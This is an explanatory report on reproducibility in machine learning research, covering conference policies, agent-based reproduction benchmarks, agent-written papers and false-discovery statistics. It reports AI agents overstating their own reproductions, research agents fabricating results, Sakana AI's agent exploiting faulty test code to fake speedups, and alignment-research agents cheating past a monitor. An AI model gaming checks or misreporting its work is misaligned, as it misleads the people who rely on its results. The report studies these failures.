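Reviewers cannot check a paper's results in the time a conference gives them, and they often disagree even about whether to accept it. In 2014, the NeurIPS organizers sent 10% of submissions to two separate groups of reviewers. The groups disagreed on about a quarter of these papers, and 57% of the papers accepted by one group were rejected by the other.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) reports the results of three measures NeurIPS took in 2019 to make checking more common. One was a policy that expected, but did not require, authors of accepted papers to release code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from less than 50% the year before to about 74%. Reviewers said that code came with the submission in 5,298 cases, and that they had looked at it in 2,255 of them.

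The organizers also introduced a checklist, which 34% of reviewers found useful. For 36% of submissions, authors answered that error bars did not apply to their results. This seems too many, since only 9% of papers listed theory as their main subject.

Finally, volunteers could choose an accepted paper and try to reproduce it. They signed up for 173 papers, about one in eight of those accepted, and the organizers reviewed 84 reports. Many participants were students whose professors had made the challenge a course project, so they received a grade for work that would have brought a researcher little credit. The organizers did not calculate a success rate, because most reports were too nuanced for a single score. They found no conclusive evidence that the program had improved the quality of papers.

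Pineau and colleagues also argue that overturning a published finding takes much more evidence than publishing it did. Several teams may have to show that a result is false before other researchers change their minds, so a check is less likely to be worth the effort. However, they point out that other groups reproduced the game-playing program AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months of their release, although both needed enormous computing power. Those groups were willing to use that much computing power because they wanted the systems for themselves.

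### Measurements and proposals from 2025 and 2026

Code release has since become less common. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined papers accepted by five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. The share with public code fell at all five in 2025, and at two the decline had begun in 2023. They put the share at 40 to 50%, depending on the conference. This is lower than the NeurIPS figure for 2019, but the two studies may have counted code differently. Papers with code had on average more than twice as many citations as papers without it. If releasing code caused the extra citations, authors would already have a strong reason to share it, but strong research groups may be more cited and also more likely to publish code.

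Because many authors will not share their code, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose checks that need only part of it. Authors would submit the automatic logs of their training runs, their model's answers, and the program that scores them. A reviewer would compare the logs with the paper and run the scoring program. In a test with five experienced reviewers, this took about 5 minutes for a short program and 45 to 60 minutes for a longer one. These checks would catch mistakes in calculating or copying scores, but not a weak baseline, since its low score would match its logs. A dishonest author could also still forge the files.

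Other proposals would reward researchers who check published work. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that conferences have no official way to correct flawed papers, so criticism ends up in informal channels. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, propose that journals and conferences attach a badge to a published paper when outsiders confirm its results. One badge would be for running the authors' code and the other for rebuilding the method independently. A failed attempt would earn no badge, so the scheme would reward researchers who confirm a real gain more than those who expose a false one. NeurIPS has gone further in 2026 with a Reproducibility Track, whose accepted papers appear alongside those of its other tracks.

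McGreivy and Hakim propose registered reports, which deal with selective publication more directly. Reviewers judge the question and the planned experiments before anyone runs them, and the journal or conference promises to publish the results whatever they are. In the example of the 100 teams, all 100 results would appear, and the errors would roughly cancel.

### Companies that pay for their own mistakes

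An AI company wastes its own money if it builds a large model using a method whose reported gain is not real, so it has a stronger reason than a university group to check whether the method works. Companies do seem cautious about adopting new methods. Developers of large models ignored most published changes to the Transformer and nearly all of the new optimizers, and later retests, including those at Google and Tencent, largely supported their decision.

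Researchers who bear the consequences of their mistakes can still make them when checking is expensive. Kaplan and colleagues worked mostly at OpenAI and had a strong incentive to get their 2020 scaling advice right, but it failed above the sizes they had tested, and the best-known correction came two years later. This case favors the difficulty of checking over poor incentives as an explanation.

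Companies also publish scores to attract customers, which gives them an incentive to report favorable results. Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score for a version of Llama 4 that it did not release. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, warn that the people who evaluate generative models often stand to gain from the evaluation. They also describe a Google DeepMind paper announcing the discovery of 2.2 million materials, among which outside reviewers found "scant evidence" of anything new or useful.

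Outsiders see very little of a company's internal checking. Pineau and colleagues found that authors from companies shared code less often than academics. Hicsonmez and colleagues list legal concerns, security and the wish to slow competitors among the reasons. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot see how many settings its developers tried or which ideas failed. A company that adopts a method may have compared the alternatives carefully or merely copied a rival. Outsiders cannot calculate how often internal results fail a retest, so the claim that companies escape the incentive problem is plausible but mostly untested.

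### How far the evidence separates the explanations

Difficulty cannot explain why researchers skipped easy checks. The teams behind the seven reasoning papers that Chandak and colleagues criticized could have looked up published starting scores for their models. The neural solvers that beat only a standard solver run on an unnecessarily fine grid are a similar case. These faults point to incentives, or at least to a research culture in which few people ask for such checks.

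Incentives do not easily explain errors that helped nobody. The DeepSpeed error damaged the work of everyone who used the faulty mode, yet it lasted about 80 weeks. The wrong answers in FrontierMath lowered every model's score, including the scores of companies that wanted to advertise high ones, yet they lasted about a year and a half. Motivated checkers have also contradicted each other. Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the accuracy drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test to a measurement error by an equally careful team, and two groups that tuned optimizers thoroughly still ranked Muon differently.

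The evidence thus favors incentives as the main cause of weak baselines and difficulty as the main cause of hidden faults in software and test data. It cannot give each a percentage, partly because each makes the other worse. A researcher has a practical reason to check a result only if

*q* × *B* > *C*,

where *q* is the probability that the check will settle the question, *B* is what the researcher gains from a settled answer, and *C* is the cost. Authors who leave out their settings raise *C* for everyone else, and they leave them out partly because reviewers do not reward including them. When *B* is close to zero, even a check that takes an afternoon may not be worthwhile. When *C* is 45 years of computing, a modest reward changes nothing.

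Changing either the reward for checking results or the difficulty of checking them, while holding the other fixed, would distinguish the two explanations better than a survey would. The NeurIPS Reproducibility Track increases the reward without making checking easier. AI agents that rebuild published methods could make checking easier, and if weak baselines remained common even then, incentives would be the more likely cause.

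## AI agents that reproduce and produce machine learning results

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, writing and running code, examining the output and deciding what to do next. Agents can attempt the kind of rebuilding that Raff did by hand, and they can also run their own experiments and write papers about them. Researchers tested both uses in 2025 and 2026.

### Reproducing 100 papers with RECLAIM

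Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked them to reproduce one result from each. They sorted the papers by what the original authors had released:

- **Run (34 papers).** The authors released code, data and trained weights, so the agent only has to get them working.
- **Retrain (33 papers).** The weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model.
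- **Reimplement (33 papers).** The code is missing, so the agent has to write it from the paper.

Before any agent started, Salunkhe and colleagues chose a target result from each paper, picking the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the central claim. For example, one paper proposes a way of adapting an image model, and the agent has to match its reported accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite photographs. If a paper states no tolerance, a score within 5% of the target counts as a match, which here means roughly 75.4% to 83.4%. The agent knows the target number but has to work out the experimental settings from the paper. It can use an Nvidia H100 processor for up to 8, 32 or 96 hours.

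Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, grades each run from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. It treats the agent's final report as a set of unverified claims and traces each number to the command that produced it. It can recompute scores from saved outputs, but it doesn't repeat the experiment. A run scores zero if, for example, the agent copied its number from the paper. These are the reproductions that the grader confirmed:

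| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |

The best rates were therefore 41% with everything released, 27% without weights and 15% without code. Agents could have reached higher rates in 2026, but Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. They also ran each agent only once per paper, so we can't tell from the table whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash is better than Muse Spark 1.2. DeepSeek's drop from the Run papers to the Reimplement papers is too large to be chance, but its drop from Run to Retrain could be. Raff's own rate without the authors' code was much higher, at 63.5%, but his standard was looser.

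Three people also graded the runs, one person per run, without seeing the model's grades. The model's F1 score against their verdicts was 0.82. F1 combines the share of the model's "reproduced" verdicts that were right with the share of true reproductions that it found, and 1 is perfect. The model confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 runs. If the people also counted 73, about 13 of the model's 73 were wrong and it missed about 13 others.

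### Why the agents failed

The agents rarely ran out of computing time. Failed runs used 29% of their budget on average, and the 48 runs with the largest budget used about 6% of it and produced one reproduction. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 runs the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file. Successful agents tended to run the authors' program. When they had to rebuild a component, they compared it with a result from the paper before using computing time on it.

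In another 76 runs, the agent ran the right experiment faithfully but missed the target. Nobody had reproduced these papers by hand on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the paper caused the miss. An agent's failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a paper.

A successful attempt is also limited evidence that a paper's claimed gain is real. For 62 of the 100 papers, the agent had to match a single number, often within 5%, a margin wider than many claimed gains.

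The agents' own verdicts were unreliable, with both overcounts and undercounts. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the grader confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the grader confirmed 27. An independent grader is therefore necessary, though it need not be expensive. The average run cost about $12, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66, including failures.

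### Easier and harder reproduction tests

Agents' performance depends heavily on the materials they receive. In CORE-Bench, an agent reruns released code to recover known results, and Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have nearly saturated the benchmark. It includes only papers whose results people could already reproduce from the code. In RECLAIM, the Run papers came with working links to code, data and weights, but the agent had to install everything on a different kind of machine. For seven papers, the settings in the released files also differed from those in the paper. These obstacles and the weaker models probably both contribute to the gap between near-saturation on CORE-Bench and 41% on RECLAIM.

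PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce 20 papers from the ICML 2024 conference without the original code. It grades them against detailed checklists that the original authors helped to write, so an agent can earn credit for part of a reproduction, whereas RECLAIM's headline rates count only complete ones. Counting partial results makes a large difference on RECLAIM's Retrain papers, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result on 22 of 33 but fully reproduced only 9.

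*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers for training agents to reproduce results. In each task, one results figure is hidden from a paper, and the agent has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate it. Many experiments don't fit within these limits, so the agent may run a smaller version that still tests the claim. A grader based on GPT-5.5 is given the original figure and scores how closely the new figure matches it, whether the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment is the one described, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it acted honestly.

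Falck and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Faraday, on these grades. Faraday, which directs GPT-5.5 as a programming tool, outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on. Part of this lead may come from learning what the grader rewards, because the same kind of grader supplied both the training signal and the final scores. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but in cases where the automatic grader had already found it better. Their ratings support the grader's judgment in those cases but don't provide an independent estimate of Faraday's lead.

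The organizers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, which covered about 2,200 papers, also distrusted the agents' reports. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, they instructed their automatic judge not to rely on an agent's assessment of its own work and rechecked every claim that a paper was false.

### Baselines built by an agent

Reproduction repeats a paper's comparison, including any weak baseline in it. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, instead had an agent build new baselines. They collected 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each study had proposed a deep learning model for a scientific problem. The agent, Claude Opus 5, received the training data and the test inputs, but not the test answers, and wrote a program to make the predictions. It could not use pretrained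 weights or a graphics processor, and the program had to finish within 30 minutes. The agent tried each task five times.

Ellington and colleagues measure how much of the published model's advantage over a trivial predictor the baseline recovers:

strength = (baseline − trivial) / (published − trivial).

If a trivial predictor, such as one that always chooses the most common category, scores 50%, the published model 90% and the agent's baseline 88%, the baseline's strength is 38/40, or 0.95. A strength of 1 or more means that the baseline matched or beat the published model.

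The median strength over the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and in 12 of them the agent's typical attempt matched or beat the published model. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because the agent did badly on a few tasks. In the six tasks with a strength below 50%, it had to work from raw sequences, structure descriptions or atomic coordinates instead of tables. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, and counting these as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged.

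The baselines took little compute to train, but not all of them were simple. Of the 157 successful programs, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. The finding is therefore that an ordinary model, built in one attempt and trained within half an hour, often does as well as the published one.

For most tasks, the documentation also gave the agent the published score to beat, which a person building a baseline for a new paper might not have. The score could not reveal the test answers, but it could show the agent whether a first version was good enough. In a separate experiment on nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues found that removing the paper's text lowered the median strength only from 0.88 to 0.82 or 0.83, while removing the training data lowered it to 0.17. The agent therefore seems to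 have learned mainly from the data rather than from remembering the study.

Ellington and colleagues rebuilt each study's test from its public data and compared the new score with the published one, without rerunning the published models. A difference in the data could therefore have helped or hurt the baseline in some of the 12 cases. They could use only studies with public data, which may not be typical. Even so, reviewers could use this check to identify papers that need a better baseline, and it takes far less work than the manual retests in recommender systems or fluid mechanics.

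### Papers written by agents

Agents that write their own papers must choose experiments and interpret results as well as run code. Falck and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues as evidence that the strongest agents are good at engineering but struggle with many of the scientific parts of replication.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that produce whole papers. The researchers reduced eight prize-winning papers from ICML 2025 to short specifications and gave these to each system. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, of which eight were too short to review. An automated review process accepted 10 of the remaining 37. Three people then reviewed each of the 10 accepted papers, knowing that a machine had written it. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews, and on average rated the papers between "reject"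 and "borderline reject". Their overall ratings correlated only weakly with those of the automated reviewers (0.29), and with ten papers the true correlation could easily be zero.

The systems mostly ran on GPT-4o, o3-mini and other models that were old by 2026, so newer models may invent less. But 59% may be too low for the systems tested, because the reviewers read the papers without repeating the experiments. One system, CycleResearcher, runs no experiments, so it must have copied or invented any experimental result in its papers. Yet the reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only a third of their reviews of its papers, the lowest share for any system.

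Developers of such systems have found the same weakness in automated review. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study of Agent Laboratory, one of the six systems, in which language models scored the system's papers 6.1 out of 10 and people scored them 3.8. For another system, AI-Researcher, the share of papers judged comparable to the human original rose from about 14% to 82% when the developers changed the judging model.

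Outsiders often lack the records they need to check these papers. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or logs, which are needed to reproduce a run. An agent can easily repeat an experiment many times and report the best attempt, and readers could not detect this from the code alone.

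An agent can also raise a score without improving anything. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its agent had made CUDA programs, which run on Nvidia processors, 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon reported that some of the speedups were not real. The company acknowledged that the agent had exploited faults in the test code that let programs avoid the check for correct answers, and withdrew the claims.

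### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, described a set-up with more protection against such errors. Its agents worked on parts of alignment that existing benchmarks can score. They looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as sycophancy (abandoning the truth to agree with a user).

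For each behavior, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Then it tried to improve on the best result so far, a procedure called hill-climbing. It optimized three to five benchmarks at once, and for each of them the evaluation program measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

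closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

The program combined these fractions into a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one benchmark. A method that achieved half of the possible improvement on each of two benchmarks scored 0.5, while one that achieved all of it on the first and none on the second scored 0.

For each behavior, Chen and colleagues hid another benchmark from the agents. The agents' instructions never mentioned it, and the operating system blocked access to its data. The agents knew the names of the hill-climbing benchmarks but never saw the test questions, because a separate program scored the trained model. Before training, a second model read each agent's code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. Each agent had to write down its method before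 seeing the result, so that it could not invent the reasons afterwards.

These precautions protected against copied test answers and against fitting a single benchmark. On all ten behaviors, the method that led the hill-climbing ranking also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. In a separate experiment, hill-climbing on only one benchmark gave no improvement that generalized, which is direct evidence that agents overfit when they optimize a single score.

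The precautions did not remove the effect of choosing the best of many noisy scores. The agents tried about 150 methods per behavior, on benchmarks that averaged about 200 questions. If 150 methods all had a true accuracy of 50% on such a benchmark and made independent errors, the best would score about nine percentage points too high. Using several benchmarks reduces this inflation, and the held-out benchmark reveals it. But Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so it became a validation set for those methods.

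These methods went through two further tests. The first applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and the improvement persisted. The second used Petri, a tool in which a language model invents conversations designed to provoke bad behavior and then grades the answers. In these main experiments nobody had selected methods by their Petri scores, and the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every behavior. The held-out benchmarks were sometimes less independent. For power-seeking, the held-out test consisted of different games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing.

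The check for side effects was weak. A method failed only if it scored clearly below the untrained model on one of three capability tests, and the tests were so short that only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points counted as clear. All ten chosen methods passed, yet all ten lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and five of them lowered it by 9.5 to 12 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. The methods therefore probably did some harm, although the main text describes general capability as preserved.

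A monitoring program flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and Chen and colleagues reported none of these as a best method. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same training, hoping for a better score by chance. Human researchers have done the same by reporting only the best of several seeds. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

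The comparison with people was unequal, a problem familiar from research on GANs. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors the ideas covered. However, the researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, so they had about four attempts per behavior, while the agents had about 150. Even if the agents' attempts had been no better on average than the researchers', the agents would have won on all seven behaviors about four times in five. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison.

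In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model reached a Petri alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because this time the agent was optimizing the Petri score directly and the figure is the best of more than 50 attempts.

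## Is capabilities research easy to check?

People can think capabilities research is easy to check and still believe that its researchers make many mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that most sciences correct themselves, because later work exposes earlier errors. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light waves, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Self-correction works well in fields such as physics, where researchers can easily test a hypothesis, and less well in fields such as psychology, where they often can't. On this account, capabilities research would belong with physics, because its targets are generally easy to measure.

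### Safe feedback

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note to colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Griffin adds that feedback has to be safe as well as informative. A drug company would learn the most about a new drug by giving it to every patient at once, but if the drug failed, the patients would already be dead. Petri-dish experiments are safe, but their results may not hold in people.

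Capabilities researchers can move between these extremes in small steps. A research idea is hard to judge in isolation, but a good one eventually raises benchmark scores, and a company that sells the resulting model can also track its profits. A bad model may bring losses or lawsuits, but the company can usually try again. Griffin claims that this feedback is safe to get, but does not claim that automating capabilities research is safe.

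*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, mentioned in the opening section, objects that a higher benchmark score may not mean a better method. Test questions can leak into the training data, and researchers can tune a method too closely to one dataset or choose a benchmark that happens to favor it. The post cites ChatGPT's sycophancy and Llama 4's score on Chatbot Arena as examples. It argues that the only final measure of a technique is whether other people use it or build on it in the long run, but concedes that feedback may be faster in machine learning than in most fields.

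Both sides therefore expect capabilities research to correct itself eventually, but they disagree about whether it will do so soon enough to help with automation. A company cannot wait for its next large training run before telling an agent whether an idea was good, so it has to reward the agent on a quicker measure, which the agent can overfit.

### How the cases answer the three questions

Checking whether a benchmark score improved is usually easy. Anyone with the code can run it again with new seeds, although this can be expensive and a few seeds can mislead. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated control tasks for reinforcement learning, reports results for eight tasks with both 3 and 20 seeds. On two of them, the uncertainty interval was wider with 20 seeds, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 differed from them.

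It is much harder to check whether the new method caused the increase, and most of the false gains came from getting this wrong. In research on GANs, metric learning and optimizers, the new scores were usually higher than the old ones, but the comparisons were unfair, and repeating an unfair comparison only confirms the published number.

If a new recipe beats the old one on a company's own task, engineers can often use it without knowing which change helped. They used batch normalization for years while the accepted explanation of why it worked was wrong. But a researcher or an agent deciding what to try next needs to know the cause. Someone who credited clipping with PPO's high scores would have worked on better clipping and ignored the code details that mattered more.

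Gains sometimes carry over to other data and tasks, but not always. Gains on ImageNet carried over roughly in full to new photographs, while the 2020 scaling advice from Kaplan and colleagues failed on models larger than the ones they had tested. A company discovers this kind of failure when it trains a large model, and the mistake is expensive but rarely dangerous.

### Checking one paper and correcting a field

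Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns a whole field over years. A reviewer has to judge a single paper within weeks, and a program that rewards an agent has to judge a single result within hours. The time between the appearance of a fault and its exposure varied enormously between cases:

| Fault | Time until exposure | How people exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4's Arena score came from an unreleased version | Days | Users compared the released model's answers |
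| Low starting score in *Spurious Rewards* | Probably a few weeks | Critics looked up published scores for the same model |
| Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | At least six engineers reviewed each suspect problem |
| Wrong answers in FrontierMath | About 18 months | An AI-assisted review flagged them and people checked |
| Gradient error in DeepSpeed | About 80 weeks | Researchers trained the same model with a second program |
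| Adam's apparent inferiority to SGD | About 2 years | Researchers tuned all the hyperparameters |
| Scaling advice that favored overly large models | About 2 years | A second company redid the analysis |
| Inflated scores on GSM8K | About 2.5 years | Writers produced 1,205 new problems |
| PPO's lead credited to clipping | About 3 years | Researchers trained at least 80 agents per estimate |
| Low published scores for the older metric-learning losses | 3 to 4 years | Researchers retuned the losses under one protocol |

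Outsiders found faults within days or weeks when they only had to compare things that already existed, but it took years when someone had to train many models or write a new test. These times are rough because most are based on publication dates, and a benchmark's scores may have become inflated long after its release. The table also leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, so typical times are probably longer.

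Researchers do not immediately change their practice when a fault is exposed. Henderson and colleagues showed in 2017 that reinforcement learning results based on a few seeds were unreliable. Four years later, Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs were still usual, although reliable medians on Atari 100k took about 50 to 100. According to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), 5 to 20 runs are now standard, but reproducibility is still a significant concern because researchers struggle to separate a method's contribution from tuning and code details. Since 2017, checks on whether a method scores higher have improved more than checks on why.

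### A thousand ideas from an automated researcher

Automated research makes chance successes much more common. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the example of a system that tests 2,000 false hypotheses overnight. At the usual 5% threshold, about 100 of them would look like discoveries.

Suppose instead that an agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which 10 really work. Its tests have 80% power, so 8 of the 10 pass. They also have a 5% false-positive rate, so about 49.5 of the 990 useless ideas pass too. Only 8 of the 57.5 apparent successes, or 14%, are real. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula. If *R* is the number of working ideas divided by the number of useless ones, α the false-positive rate and 1 − β the power, then

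share of successes that are real = (1 − β)*R* / ((1 − β)*R* + α).

The agent now tests each apparent success once more, independently. On average, 6.4 of the 8 real ones pass again, but only about 2.5 of the 49.5 false ones do. The share of successes that are real rises to 72%. A second repeat raises it to 98% but leaves only about 5 of the 10 working ideas.

These figures depend heavily on how many ideas work, and *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics have called Ioannidis's assumptions pessimistic. If 100 of the 1,000 ideas worked, 64% of the first successes would be real, as would 97% of those that succeeded again when repeated once. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, examined public logs of agents improving machine learning code and found that 70% of changes were helpful in the first two rounds, but only 43% from the sixth round on.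 "Helpful" presumably means that the recorded score improved, so some of these changes may have been lucky. The decline still suggests that an agent's successes become less trustworthy the longer it works, because the share of good ideas falls while the chance that a bad idea succeeds by luck does not.

Andrej Karpathy's experiment gives a lower rate. Fortune (2026) reports that his agent ran 700 experiments in two days on the training of a small language model and found 20 changes that made it faster. If all 700 changes had been useless and the false-positive rate had been 5%, about 35 would have looked helpful, so the count of 20 is weak evidence on its own, though Karpathy may have used a stricter test. The 20 changes together also made a larger model train 11% faster, which is better evidence. At least some of them worked, but we can't tell which from the combined speedup.

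Low statistical power makes the problem worse than a low rate of good ideas alone would. If each test had the 29% power of the five-seed experiment described earlier, only 5.5% of the ideas that passed the first test in the example would work. Among ideas that also passed a repeat test, the share would be 25%, but on average fewer than one of the 10 working ideas would pass both.

Repeats also lose their value when researchers report only the favorable ones. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula to cases where at least *r* of *n* independent studies succeed. In the example, an idea that passes two tests out of two has a 72% chance of being real. If the agent ran ten tests of each idea and kept every idea that passed at least twice, it would keep about 85 useless ideas along with all 10 good ones, so only about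 10% of the ideas it kept would be real. A reader therefore needs to know how many tests failed.

Some agent systems already repeat their tests, with limited effect. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system that keeps a current best program and estimates σ, the standard deviation between runs of the same code. The system immediately accepts a new program that beats the current best by more than 2σ. If the gain is smaller, it reruns the new program with another seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the current best.

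If the current best score comes from a single typical run and the new program is no better, the chance that one run beats it by more than 2σ is about 8%, because the difference between two noisy runs has a standard deviation of 1.4σ. Some smaller gains also pass the second run, which brings the total chance of acceptance to about a third, compared with a half if the system accepted any improvement. The rate should fall later in the search, because the recorded best score then includes some luck and is harder to beat. Even so, such a rule may not meet the 5% standard in the example.

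### Errors that a repeat does not remove

Chance errors differ from one test to the next, so repeats filter them out. Other errors come back every time because all the tests have something in common, such as contaminated questions or an undertuned baseline. Suppose that 20 of the 990 useless ideas in the example benefit from such a fault and always pass:

| Tests passed | Real successes | False successes by chance | False successes from the shared fault | Share real | Share real without the fault |
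|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 48.5 | 20 | 10% | 14% |
| Two | 6.4 | 2.4 | 20 | 22% | 72% |
| Three | 5.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 20% | 98% |

The third test makes matters slightly worse, because it removes real successes and leaves the 20 false ones in place. Ioannidis treats such faults separately from chance and calls them bias. If *u* is the share of useless ideas that pass because of bias, then even perfect tests, which never miss a good idea or pass a bad one by chance, cannot raise the share of real successes above

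1 − *u*/(*R* + *u*),

as Ioannidis (2007) explains in his reply to critics. Here that limit is one third, since 10 good ideas and 20 biased ones would remain.

To remove an error that the tests share, a repeat has to change the source of that error. Zhang and colleagues wrote new arithmetic problems, Musgrave and colleagues retuned the old losses, and Limozin and colleagues trained the same model with a different program. If the second test in the example used fresh data and a well-tuned baseline, and so caught 18 of the 20 biased ideas, 59% of the remaining successes would be real. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers design experiments to challenge the agent's hypothesis, arguing that agents can otherwise produce many plausible positive results with very little effort.

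Rerunning the same code is often too weak a check, because a result may depend on how an idea was implemented. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several programs for each of a set of ideas for improving predictions on tabular data. They selected the best-scoring program on one part of the data and measured it on another. In the simpler of two set-ups, the selected programs beat the baseline by 0.48 percentage points, but new programs written from the same ideas beat it by only 0.10. In the other, where the agent had more freedom, the gains were 0.80 and 0.35.

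Rerunning the programs with new seeds would seldom have exposed this difference, because between 69% and 83% of them scored exactly the same with all three seeds. The selected program was better on the new data, but the idea behind it was less effective than the program's score suggested. The higher figure is therefore reliable for a company that wants to reuse the code, while the lower one is a better guide for a researcher who wants to build on the idea. A few of the 18 tasks in this comparison produced most of the average difference, and the difference on the typical task was only about 0.03 points.

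Agents can also introduce a shared error when they analyze data. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes experiments in which coding agents analyzed data with no real effect and reported a p-value below 0.05 for nearly every analysis. If the false-positive rate in the worked example were near 100%, about 1% of the successes would be real, and a repeat by the same agent would add almost no evidence.

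A correction that replays the agent's analysis many times brought the rate back to 4.2–5.9%. In one design, the median correction multiplied the agent's p-value by 19, so a reported 0.002 would become about 0.04. These were general statistical analyses, and an agent that has to beat a fixed score on hidden test data has less freedom to choose its method. The correction would also be impractical when each replay includes a long training run.

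Several agents checking each other's work would help more if their mistakes were unrelated. According to *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), when the errors of *m* agents have a correlation of ρ, their combined evidence is worth that of only

*m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

independent agents. However many agents a company adds, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and an unlimited number would be worth 1.3. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3, so three people are worth about two independent ones.

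Forecasting is a different task from judging experiments, so the exact figures may not carry over. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Both effects would be strongest if a company used copies of its best model as both researcher and reviewer.

### Alignment research measured by benchmarks

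Alignment researchers who measure progress with benchmarks face the same problems of noise, tuning and overfitting as capabilities researchers. Anthropic's automated researchers, described in the previous section, got no improvement that generalized when they optimized a single benchmark. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper on the same project, lists other limits. The evaluations only approximate misbehavior in real use, nobody tested whether the gains last after extensive further training on other tasks, and the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

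For this kind of work, capabilities and alignment results differ fairly little in how easy they are to check. Carlsmith sees a possible advantage for alignment researchers, because their experiments often need much less compute. That would make it easier for them to add seeds and tune baselines, but it would not help them choose the right benchmark.

Carlsmith also hopes that companies will solve the evaluation problems that capabilities and alignment research share, and that alignment researchers could then use the solutions. One shared problem is choosing what to work on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a test with 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from submissions to the ICLR conference and labeled with reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve leading models all tended to judge the proposals too favorably. The reviewers' scores are noisy, but noise does not easily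 explain why all twelve models were biased in the same direction.

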